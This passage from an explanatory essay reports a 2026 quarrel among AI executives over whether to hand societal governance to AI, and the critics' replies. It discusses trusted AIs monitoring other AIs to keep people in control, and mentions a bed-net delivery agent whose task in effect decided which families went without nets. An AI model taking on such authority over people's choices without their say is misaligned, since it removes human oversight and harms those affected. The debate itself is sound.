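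Mills also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they would make worse decisions. Rivals took the other side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

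Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that people must not give up their self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions don't justify giving up self-government. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the phrase Altman had used earlier that month about a gradual handover.

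Amodei distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought more autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases because it would save lives, but accepted that some uses might need limits, including AI that builds the next AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans like "human control and agency" without doing anything different in their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

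The executives' stated positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. They all reject government by AI, and their companies all sell systems that do more and more work unsupervised. The distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but some cases are hard to classify. Driving a car is a task with an agreed aim and a countable result. The agent that delivered bed nets also had a task, but completing it meant deciding which families went without nets. If governments count such work as only automation, they could give AI a great deal of authority while opposing that in principle.

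Critics disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he favours AI handover. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate, based on an impression rather than a survey, that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety favour handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but complains that none of the AI companies has a workable alternative.

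The OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak has suggested using trusted AIs to monitor the others so that people stay in control. Mowshowitz answers that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to impose. Mowshowitz knows of only one plan that avoids handing control to AI and is less likely to end badly than doing so, which is not to build superintelligent AI. That would still allow a calculator that ranks malaria programmes, because a machine can give useful advice on bed nets long before it is capable enough to run the world.
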